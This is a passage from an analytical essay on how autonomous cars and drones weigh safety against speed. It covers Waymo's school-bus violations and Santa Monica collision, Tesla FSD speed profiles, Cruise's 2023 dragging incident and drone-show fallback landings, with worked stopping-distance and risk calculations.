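The car should still wait. Even if $p$ were 0.5 before the car asked, a "No" would reduce the probability only to 2 percent, which is 20 times the threshold. A second, independent "No" would lower it to about 0.04 percent, and the car could go. But two assistants watching the same poor video may make the same mistake, so their answers would not be fully independent.

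These numbers are invented, and Waymo's real ones could be quite different, but the example shows why an answer that lets the car go must be much more reliable than one that keeps it stopped. The car still needs some way to leave, or it could sit indefinitely beside a parked bus that has finished its route. It could wait for the bus to move, or ask a second assistant after about a minute.

### What is not known about the objective

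NHTSA's December 2025 questions to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), give a good idea of what the regulator did not know. NHTSA asked by what criteria the software or a remote assistant may decide to pass a stopped school bus, whether the approach differs between places, and how often each car had encountered a stopped bus.

The public documents do not show whether Waymo's software treats staying stopped as a constraint or weighs it against delay. If it weighs the two, a long enough wait could lead the car to move. The documents also do not specify how much confidence the software requires to treat a bus as signalling, what the car does if no assistant replies, or what the recall report means by "other enhancements" to the car's behaviour around buses.

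Waymo told FOX Business that, according to its records, its cars proceeded cautiously when no one was present. The recall report contains a similar defence, that the car's sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working as it passed the bus. But if a car may pass whenever it detects nobody, it relies on its own estimate of the risk instead of following the legal rule, and the bus hides the children most likely to run out from behind it. Children also learn that they can cross when the stop arm is out, which is safe only if drivers stop whether or not they can see a child.

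In another Austin case, Audacy reports that the NTSB is reviewing vehicles that drove past lowered railway-crossing arms. Here too, a driver has to wait for the signal to end, even if no train is in sight.

### The speed of the car in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. The girl got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the road and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV in front of it. She reported minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked and adds that other children and a crossing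 guard were nearby.

In a response quoted by Blad, Waymo said its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, in its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. That difference matters a great deal to a child, and it counts in the software's favor. But the comparison assumes the human driver would also have started at 17 mph, and a careful person might have been driving more slowly beside a school at drop-off time.

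A car that travels at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to begin braking and then brakes steadily at $a$ needs a stopping distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If the car braked at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it travelled 2.3 metres before the brakes came on and another 3.6 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph. It was therefore about 5.9 metres from the point of impact when the girl came into view. A human driver starting from the same distance and braking equally hard would have hit her at 14 mph if their delay was about 0.6 seconds. That is a quick reaction, so Waymo does not seem to have exaggerated its software's advantage by modelling a slow human.

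| Driver and initial speed | Distance before braking (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total needed (m) | Result with 5.9 m available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 17 mph | 2.3 | 4.1 | 6.4 | Hits her at 6 mph |
| Software, 15 mph | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.2 | Stops 0.7 m short |
| Software, 10 mph | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 | Stops 3.1 m short |
| Attentive human, 17 mph | 4.6 | 4.1 | 8.7 | Hits her at 14 mph |
| Attentive human, 10 mph | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.1 | Stops 1.8 m short |

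An attentive human at 10 mph does better than the software at 17 mph. The software would also have stopped in time from 15 mph, whatever the delay and steady braking rate, provided both are the same at 15 mph as at 17. The table assumes that the girl appears at the same distance in every case. A slower car would have been somewhere else at that moment, so the table compares speeds but does not show what would have happened that morning.

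The 15 mph comparison is relevant because a zone with that limit ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. By the estimate above, the car was only about 6 metres past the end of the zone when the girl came into view. Ordinary acceleration could have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in that distance, so its speed alone does not show that it broke the lower limit. But the end of a zone is only a proxy for where children stop running into the road, and speeding up as soon as the limit allows relies on that proxy being exact.

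Driving 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 takes about nine seconds longer. That delay is acceptable on a few streets at drop-off time, but if the car slowed down this much beside every parked vehicle in the city, the service would be very slow and drivers behind might overtake dangerously. The objective therefore has to make speed depend on how likely it is that a child is hidden from view, and in this case there were strong signs that one might be.

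No sensor on the car could have seen through the SUV. Under the test from the first section, the car's prediction was at fault if the car would have slowed down given the correct probability that a child would run out. If it would still have driven at 17 mph to save a few seconds, its objective was at fault. Waymo has not published enough to show which it was. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, which covers its speed before the girl appeared as well as its reaction afterwards.

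### A good average and a broken rule

When CBS News asked about the school buses, Waymo cited its overall safety record. It claimed a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). NPR reports that Waymo claims 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

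This record gives Waymo a serious argument against the pause that Austin's school district wanted, which would have stopped robotaxi service for more than eight hours a day. Many riders would have taken human-driven cars instead, and if those really have five times as many injury crashes, the pause could have led to more injuries than it prevented. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, an estimated 42 million times a year according to Blad. The district also asked for a guarantee of compliance, which no driver, human or automated, can give.

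But the average covers mostly driving that has nothing to do with school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes the November update made its cars better than humans around school buses. Outsiders cannot check this properly without knowing how many stopped buses the cars meet, but they can roughly compare the rates of illegal passing before the fix. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the estimated 42 million illegal passes come to one every 76,000 miles. Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week, so Austin's 19 violations in just over 12 weeks come to one every 1.3 million miles. However, those miles come from every city where Waymo operates. If a tenth of them were in Austin, the local rate was one violation every 130,000 miles, which is better than the human estimate by less than a factor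 of two. The Austin count also leaves out any violation that no camera recorded.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the passes were safe. If each illegal pass had a 1 percent chance of hitting a child, a risk nobody would accept, there would still be about a 79 percent chance of no collision in 24 passes.

Repeated breaches by Waymo's cars also differ from the same number of breaches by separate human drivers, because the cars run the same software and a fault can recur across the fleet until engineers remove it. Waymo knew about this fault by October 2025. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks when a company should stop operating if it has proof that its "computer driver" is breaking road rules. He points out that Waymo had options short of a full stop, such as putting safety drivers in the cars. Waymo could perhaps also have kept its cars away from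 scheduled bus stops at the relevant times.

A better average safety record is a strong reason to let robotaxis operate. It does not excuse a known breach that Waymo could have avoided without giving up much, because it could have protected the children at the bus stops and kept nearly all of the safety benefit. Waymo can suspend part of its service, as it did in November 2026 when it stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets after two traffic incidents prompted California regulators to step in (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). Austin had less power to insist because, as the Texas Tribune notes, Texas city officials may not regulate autonomous vehicles. The school district could ask for a pause and send citations, but Waymo still decided how much risk to accept near the district's buses.

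## Tesla's driving profiles and what users want from a car

Tesla lets owners choose part of the objective for its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) by setting how fast and how assertively the car drives. Waymo makes these choices for its robotaxis, and a rider who dislikes the style can only take another car. FSD can steer, brake and change lanes on most roads, but the version sold to car owners is a level 2 system, so the owner must watch the road and counts as the driver. Some of the settings Tesla has offered make the car break traffic law.

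### The rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla released a version of FSD that could roll through stop signs. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this. The feature had to be enabled in the FSD profile settings. The car had to be traveling at less than 5.6 mph toward an all-way stop, where drivers from every direction must stop, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or lower. Visibility had to be sufficient, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition wasn't met, the car stopped completely.

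Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and a software update disabled the feature. *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign*, a copy of NHTSA's recall data, gives a completion rate of 100 percent.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). He had a point about stopping distance, because a car at 5.6 mph stops in about 1.2 metres under the braking assumptions used for the Santa Monica crash (a 0.3-second delay, then 7 m/s²). But the feature relied on the car detecting everyone nearby, and a full stop is most useful when a driver or a camera has missed somebody. The violation came from the car's objective, since Tesla had designed it to break the law and it would have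 done so even with perfect sensors.

Tesla removed the feature even though the driver had switched it on. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD, partly because the software did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

### From a chosen speed to a named profile

Drivers could once set how far above the speed limit FSD should go. Version 14 removed that control in October 2025. After the update, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel selected a profile instead, according to Tesla release notes quoted in TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025). The update also added a slow profile called Sloth, and a fast one called Mad Max followed within weeks. "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed," Tesla wrote in notes quoted by The Autopian.

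The table compares the profile definitions in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, with what technology columnist Larry Magid found when he tried four of the profiles. His results, reported in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, come from one car running an early release of version 14.

| Profile | Tesla's definition | What Magid found |
|---|---|---|
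| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit | Stayed within the limit |
| Chill | Slower lanes, minimal lane changes | A couple of mph over |
| Standard | Normal speed, matches the flow of traffic | 70 mph in a 65 zone, 30 mph in a 20 school zone |
| Hurry | Faster, more lane changes | 75 mph in a 65 zone |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, more lane changes | Did not try it |

FSD also uses posted limits, navigation data, nearby traffic and past data from other Teslas, so a profile does not correspond to a fixed speed. Software updates can also change how FSD drives. Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy* reports complaints that Standard was too fast, and a January 2026 case of Mad Max driving at 32 mph in a 35 mph zone. That month, Tesla made Sloth the default for new owners, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026).

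### What NHTSA is examining

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. Its opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), covers about 2.9 million vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, and 23 injuries. In most reports, the car ran a red light or entered an oncoming lane. Some cars seem to have stopped fully at a red light, then driven on before it changed, much as Waymo's cars did at school buses.

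Something other than the objective may have caused these violations. Several happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the software misread that intersection. Some drivers also complained that the car displayed the wrong signal. NHTSA considers the driver fully responsible for obeying traffic law, so it is asking whether FSD makes illegal moves too suddenly for a driver to prevent them.

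Speed is a smaller part of this investigation. In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), to answer by 19 January 2026. By then it had 62 complaints. The request's definition of the alleged defect covers responses to signals, signs and lane markings, but does not mention speeding or profiles. NHTSA had separately asked Tesla about Mad Max in October and stressed that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible", according to Claims Journal (2025). The agency does not appear to have closed or upgraded PE25012 since.

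In a newer case, NHTSA received a petition on 23 September 2026 alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. It opened a review, DP26010, on 9 October. The review's opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. Three are social media reports that came with the petition, and the fourth may be the petition itself, so there is still little evidence. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide, and a formal investigation will begin only if it grants the petition.

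Holding the driver responsible does not resolve this second case. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) relays the point that an owner who selects Mad Max remains responsible for the car, but Tesla alone determines a robotaxi's speed past a school. NHTSA's *OVSC Resume* (2026) notes that some of these robotaxis are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. A rider who thought a Cybercab was going too fast could not take over.

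### Ten miles an hour over the limit

In two of Magid's tests, his car drove 10 mph over the limit. In Hurry, it did 75 mph on an open stretch of freeway with a limit of 65. In Standard, it passed a school at 30 mph where the limit was 20. If the freeway was completely empty, whether the car drove as it should have depends on whose preferences the setting is meant to follow and how much those people know.

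| What the setting might track | Empty motorway, limit 65 | Beside a school, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|
| What the user chooses | Hurry, so 75 mph | Standard, so 30 mph |
| What the user would choose if informed | Perhaps 75 mph | Almost certainly 20 mph or less |
| What the user may lawfully ask for | Up to 65 mph | Up to 20 mph |
| What bystanders would accept | Perhaps 75 mph, since hardly anyone is near | 20 mph at most, and less when children are about |

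A user's choice of profile is weak evidence of the speed they want. Magid chose Standard near the school only as an experiment, after checking that no children were present, and promised never to do it again. An ordinary driver might select Standard on the motorway and forget to change it before reaching a school, even though they want to drive more slowly there.

An informed driver would know how much time the extra speed saves and how much danger it adds. Under the same braking assumptions as before, a car at 20 mph stops in 8.4 metres, while a car that starts at 30 mph is still doing about 24 mph at that point. Driving 200 metres past a school at the higher speed saves 7.5 seconds. Driving ten miles of empty motorway at 75 mph instead of 65 saves 74 seconds, and the main drawbacks are extra energy use, a possible ticket and a more violent crash if something goes wrong, which some informed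 drivers would accept.

The law permits neither speed. Police may tolerate driving slightly over the limit, as Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026) describes in Quebec, but this does not give drivers a right to speed that they can pass on to a machine. The limit is also only a maximum. The Waymo car in Santa Monica was below the limit, but people near that school might reasonably have wanted it to go slower.

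Designers could ask bystanders what they would accept, but they seldom do. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), people drove near merging automated cars and then described the experience. Some found the automated cars aggressive, or could not tell whether they were about to speed up or stop. Designers cannot get this kind of evidence from people inside the automated car.

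In Magid's school test, the car's screen showed the 20 mph limit as the car drove past the school at 30, so the software had apparently read the limit correctly and exceeded it anyway. This suggests that the fault was in the objective rather than in perception. However, this was only one trip, and the car might have slowed down if it had detected children.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

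If drivers' choices of profile are unreliable, a car could instead infer what its owner wants from how they drive. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, as opposed to the stated preferences that people report. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people's own driving reveals how they want to be driven.

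The researchers recruited 15 students, who first drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session, each student rode as a passenger through some of the same traffic situations, grouped into four tasks. Each task came in four styles: the student's own, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students would not recognise their own driving. The students rated each ride for comfort, safety, everyday preference and similarity to their own driving. To compare styles, the researchers combined measures such as following distance and turning speed into a defensiveness score.

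On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own ($p = 0.012$), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task. Yet on each task, between 80 and 93 percent preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, so people seem to want a car that drives the way they think they drive. The defensiveness of the preferred style correlated strongly with that of the style they thought was their own ($r = 0.86$), which correlated much less with how they really drove ($r = 0.40$). Between 46 and 67 percent failed to identify their own driving.

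The study is small, and it probably overstates the certainty of its results, because it counts ratings of different tasks by the same 15 people as independent observations. The preference for defensive driving was significant on only two of the four tasks. On another, which required changing lanes around a slowing car, the students had driven so cautiously that on average they preferred a more aggressive style than their own. They were also in no hurry, so they had little reason to mind a slow ride, and the simulator did not move, which may have weakened their sense of speed.

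More recent work supports the main finding. *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) compared how people drove with the automated style they preferred. The two often differed, and the preferred automated style was slower and smoother, with larger gaps to the car in front. But findings in the wider literature vary. A review on Encyclopedia.pub describes two studies in which both aggressive and defensive drivers preferred a defensive car, one that found no clear preference among aggressive drivers, and one in which people preferred their own style.

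Copying the owner is therefore a poor way to set a car's speed, but a more cautious car won't necessarily suit everyone. Basu and colleagues also found that preferences changed with the traffic situation, which is a problem for any profile that stays the same on the motorway and near a school.

### Changing the reward when a passenger asks

A car can instead take requests during the trip. In the simulated system described in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, a language model interprets what the passenger says as "fast", "comfort" or "stop". The first two requests each select a driving policy that the developers trained on its own reward function. Leaving out the terms for collisions, red lights and pedestrian crossings, the rewards below the speed limit are

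$$R_{\text{fast}} = 2f_{\text{TTC}} + 3f_{\text{gap}} + 3\,\frac{v}{v_{\text{lim}}},$$

$$R_{\text{comfort}} = 2f_{\text{TTC}} + 1.5f_{\text{gap}} - \text{jerk}^2 + 1.5\,\frac{v}{v_{\text{lim}}}.$$

Here $f_{\text{TTC}}$ penalises coming within two seconds of a collision, $f_{\text{gap}}$ rewards following distances typical of human drivers, and $v/v_{\text{lim}}$ is the car's speed as a fraction of the limit. A request for comfort halves the weights on speed and gap and adds a penalty for jerk, but does not change the weight on avoiding a collision. Above the limit, both policies lose the speed reward and incur the same penalty, so a request for "fast" means a speed close to the limit.

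This divides the objective better than Tesla does, because the passenger controls mostly what the passenger feels. But the car is only penalized for exceeding the speed limit, not prevented from doing so. The reward for "stop" depends only on the car's speed and acceleration, with no term for stopping on a pedestrian crossing or in front of a lorry. The simulation also had a single lane in each direction, so it left out overtaking and lane changes.

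Researchers usually test such systems by checking whether the car does what the user asked. In *Drive My Way* (2026), evaluators watched clips of a car driving under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions. They found that aggressive instructions produced higher speeds and shorter following distances, which counted as success. A car that follows too closely on request therefore scores higher than one that declines.

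### The case for user control and its limits

One reason to give users a say is that only the person in the car knows whether the ride makes them sick or whether they would rather arrive late than feel rushed. Another is trust, because a driver who finds the car's speed alarming will switch the system off. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, reports that he switched it off on ordinary roads after the Standard profile took his car to 78 km/h in a 50 zone and he got a ticket. He writes that he would have capped the car at 65 with the old control. He also argues that an automated car should be able to keep up with surrounding traffic, since nobody wants it to hold exactly 50 while everyone else does 60.

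The traffic argument has some force on a busy motorway, where a much slower car forces others to brake or change lanes. It does not apply on an empty motorway, where driving faster only saves time. Following it near a school can do harm, because a car that matches the speed of other drivers will speed when they do.

The main objection to letting users choose the speed is that other people bear some of the risk. A driver who passes a school at 30 mph gains 7.5 seconds, while a child who steps out bears most of the added danger without having agreed to it. If the driver's time is worth $20 an hour, the gain is worth about 4 cents. At the US government's figure of $11.6 million for a statistical life, that would justify an added risk of death of at most one in 280 million.

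But this objection justifies only an upper limit on the speed users can choose, and gives Tesla no reason to stop them from choosing a lower one. A driver who wants to travel at exactly the speed limit must now choose between Sloth, which drives below it, and Chill, which in Magid's test drove slightly above it. Letting drivers set any maximum speed up to the legal limit would return most of the useful control without letting them impose more risk on others. It would not satisfy Lambert, who wants to set a speed above the limit, and the car would sometimes obstruct traffic on a fast-moving motorway. If regulators think that matters, they could let drivers slightly exceed the limit on motorways but not near schools.

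In August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called maximum-speed control "an anti pattern" and wrote that the company was working on learning users' "implied preferences" instead, according to Teslarati. That could spare drivers from constantly changing profiles, but drivers' corrections mostly reveal what bothers the people inside the car. Tesla can learn from a driver who taps the brake because they dislike the speed, but it may have no record of a pedestrian jumping back from the kerb.

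## What to do after a failure: Cruise's pull-over and drones that must land

A driving profile sets how a car behaves while everything is working. After a crash or a fault, the car switches to its fallback settings and usually stops or pulls over. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled over with a woman trapped underneath it.

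### The collision in San Francisco

Most of the public evidence comes from investigations that Cruise paid for. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a partly redacted engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two timelines and drew the safety lessons that both investigations had treated as outside their scope.

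At about 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
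|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the car is about 6.5 metres from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's motion |
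| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers a fault state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. That is hard to reconcile with the timings. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from where it would hit her, and from 17.6 mph it could have stopped in under 10 metres, allowing half a second for the brakes to respond. It had tracked both the woman and the Nissan and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but its planner checked only whether either would enter its own path. The robotaxi's collision with her was mainly a failure of prediction, while the dragging had other causes.

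### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact had occurred and how serious it seemed. If the software had recognised this impact as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Instead, it registered a side impact and chose a milder response, an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

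The mistake arose because the car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar. Just before the impact, she was lying so close to the front of the car that only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, and the software placed her beside the car. The software had also failed to keep classifying her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference at this stage because it treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user.

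An error in the car's map also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped and had no need to move, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still despite misreading the collision.

The car never recognised that it was dragging somebody, although her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. It stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault. If it hadn't detected a fault, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Koopman points out that the resulting "immediate stop" was gradual. The car never exceeded 7.7 mph while dragging her, yet it took three seconds to halt after detecting the fault, an average deceleration of at most 1.2 m/s². Braking that gently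 is reasonable for a car with a faulty wheel sensor.

### What the pull-over rule left out

Leaving the traffic lane after a crash is usually sensible, because a stationary car blocks other traffic and may be hit from behind. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company designed its cars to "minimize safety risks and other disruption" after a collision, which in many cases meant pulling over. Cruise had also been criticized for earlier incidents in which its robotaxis blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design, though neither investigation established that it did.

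The pull-over rule addressed the danger of staying stopped in the road but gave too little weight to the danger of moving. Driving ten metres to the kerb adds little risk after most collisions between cars, but after a collision with a person it can be the most dangerous thing the car does, because the person may be lying under it or against a wheel.

A rough calculation shows how sure the car should have been before it moved. Suppose that waiting one minute for a remote assistant would delay 20 drivers by a minute each, which costs about $7 if their time is worth $20 an hour. Suppose the wait also carries a one-in-10,000 chance of another crash costing $100,000, which adds $10. Let the cost of dragging a trapped person be $1.2 million, about a tenth of the US government's figure for a death. If the wait would prevent the dragging, moving at once is worthwhile only if the probability $p$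 that somebody is trapped satisfies

$$p < \frac{7 + 10}{1{,}200{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{70{,}000}.$$

A car that has just hit a presumed pedestrian and lost track of them cannot be that sure. Cruise's car waited a twentieth of a second. Its remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, after the pull-over had begun, and one of them reported seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet. Even a short wait might therefore have been enough. Koopman recommends waiting, and argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it.

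By the test used for the earlier cases, the dragging began with a perception error, because a car with perfect perception would have detected where the woman was and stayed still. But Cruise's engineers also wrote a bad rule for the sensors the car had. Those sensors had a poor view of the ground beside and underneath the car, where a person is likely to be after a collision. The rule let the car move because it had detected nobody in the way, even though it could not have seen somebody there. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

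### The recall

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the pull-over and the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless fleet nationwide two days later, and on 2 November it recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles. Cruise said a car with the updated software would have stayed stopped in the same crash.

The recall filing does not explain how the update changed the car's behaviour after a collision. The recalled software both located the impact and selected the response, so the update could have improved the detection, changed the response, or done both. If Cruise only trained the software to recognise this kind of frontal impact, a car could still drag a person whom its sensors missed in some other way. A rule against moving after any suspected collision with a person would cover those cases too, but stopped cars would block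 lanes more often.

Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by then. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5 and 39 percent, so Cruise may have been unlucky or its estimate may have been too low. Either way, ordinary test driving would have been a poor way to find the fault. Engineers could have found it more easily by asking where the injured person might be in every type of collision after which the car would move.

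### Fallbacks for drones

Cruise could fix its car by making it stay still, but a drone cannot stay where it is for long. As Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts (2026) point out in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, an aircraft "cannot simply pull over". Every fallback ends with the drone on the ground, and the designer has to choose a fallback without knowing what will be below the drone when it is needed.

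| Fallback | Why it often works | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Gives the pilot time to find the problem | The battery is nearly empty, or the wind is too strong for the drone to hold its position |
| Return to launch | The pilot has already checked that site | The drone has lost track of its position, or the way back crosses a crowd |
| Land at once | Keeps the remaining flight short | The drone is above a motorway |
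| Open a parachute | Slows the impact | The drone is too low for the parachute to open, or wind will carry it into traffic |
| Cut power | Stops the propellers and keeps the drone from flying further away | There are people underneath |

Wind makes hovering and descending by parachute worse responses to a failure. A drone that can fly at no more than 12 metres per second drifts backwards at 4 m/s, or 240 metres a minute, when it tries to hover in a 16 m/s wind. A parachute that sinks at 5 m/s takes 20 seconds to come down from 100 metres, and a 10 m/s wind carries it about 200 metres in that time.

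In July 2023, an operator launched 500 drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne. Soon after launch, the pilot saw that several drones were out of position, but the swarm automatically set off for the show area anyway, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*. The wind at times reached double the drones' limit of 8 m/s (DroneXL, 2025). The pilot put the swarm into a hold, which does little for a drone that the wind is already carrying away, and 427 drones were lost. The automatic departure was arguably a worse fault than the hold, because a swarm that is out of position is easiest to recover while it is still close to the launch site.

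### The Sydney light show

On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a show at the Vivid Sydney festival. DroneXL (2026) reports that 83 fell into the water at Darling Harbour and six onto the boardwalk. Nobody was hurt.

The operator, Skymagic, blamed an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after take-off. In a statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, the company said some drones began "failsafe landing procedures" because they could no longer determine their positions accurately. Its pilots ordered the rest to stop in the air while they assessed the problem, then sent them home. The show therefore used three of the fallbacks in the table.

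Landing at once was a defensible choice for the 89 drones. A drone that doesn't know where it is can't fly home reliably and may end up over the spectators if it tries. Coming straight down needs much less information. It would have been dangerous over a full stadium, but it was safe here, mainly because the operator had put the show above water and kept the public out of the area below.

Accounts differ on how well that exclusion zone worked. Skymagic says no drone crossed the safety boundary. A harbour worker quoted in Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* said drones fell "within metres" of people he was with, and another said they nearly hit workers on the marina wharf. Skymagic and the workers could both be right if those workers were inside the boundary or just beyond it, but then the boundary left very little margin. Pyrotechnics may have added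 to the danger. Tomlin (2026), in *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not*, cites reports that around 100 of the drones carried them.

The explanation so far comes from the operator. The ATSB opened an investigation and expected to complete it in the last quarter of the year (ATSB, 2026). The investigation could settle whether the 89 drones made controlled landings, as Skymagic's wording suggests, or fell, as it appeared to people watching. The difference matters because how badly a drone injures someone depends largely on its speed.

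A show in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024 went much worse, although fewer drones were out of control. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the NTSB found that the flight area was misaligned by 59 feet (18 metres), which moved it closer to the spectators, and that the pilot had not updated the drones' virtual boundary. The pilot lost control of 43 drones but continued the show, and told investigators that intervening could have created more hazards. One drone hit a seven-year-old boy at about 45 mph, and he needed open-heart surgery. That type of drone weighs only 2.18 pounds (about 1 kg), according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB report into Orlando drone accident finds multiple errors*. The pilot's worry about intervening had some basis, since a sudden command can make things worse, but the operator could not rely on any fallback once the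 drones were over an area it had not planned for.

### Estimating the harm on the ground

The usual estimate of the danger to people below multiplies five quantities:

$$E = P \times \rho \times A \times u \times f.$$

Here $E$ is the expected number of deaths, $P$ the probability of an uncontrolled descent, $\rho$ the number of people per square metre, $A$ the area the falling drone strikes, $u$ the share of people not sheltered by a building or vehicle, and $f$ the probability that a person hit by the drone dies.

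Take a delivery drone that falls out of control once in 10,000 flight hours, strikes an area of 2 square metres and kills half the people it hits. Over a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre ($\rho = 0.01$), three-quarters of them under cover, the estimate is

$$E = 0.0001 \times 0.01 \times 2 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 2.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

deaths per flight hour, or one in 4 million hours. Over an open-air concert with one person per square metre and no shelter, it is one in 10,000 hours, which is 400 times as high.

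The formula's inputs are often poor. Census figures record where people live, so they can show a park as empty on the afternoon of a festival. The result is also an average over many flights. Once a motor has failed, the drone needs current data on who is below it, and $P$ depends partly on what the drone does next.

### Two places to land

Suppose a delivery drone with a failing motor can land in a market square 100 metres away or in an empty field a kilometre away. It is certain to reach the square and can descend there slowly. If the square has one person per 20 square metres, and the drone strikes an area of 1 square metre and has a 1 percent chance of killing anyone it touches, the expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

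Landing in the field would harm nobody, but there is a probability $q$ that the motor gives out on the way and the drone drops onto a street. If the streets have one person per 200 square metres, half of them under cover, and the other figures are those of the uncontrolled fall above, such a fall causes 0.005 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 expected deaths. The field is therefore safer as long as

$$0.0025\,q < 0.0005,$$

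which means as long as $q$ is below 20 percent. Mejias and Roberts make the general point that the safest landing site is not always the closest.

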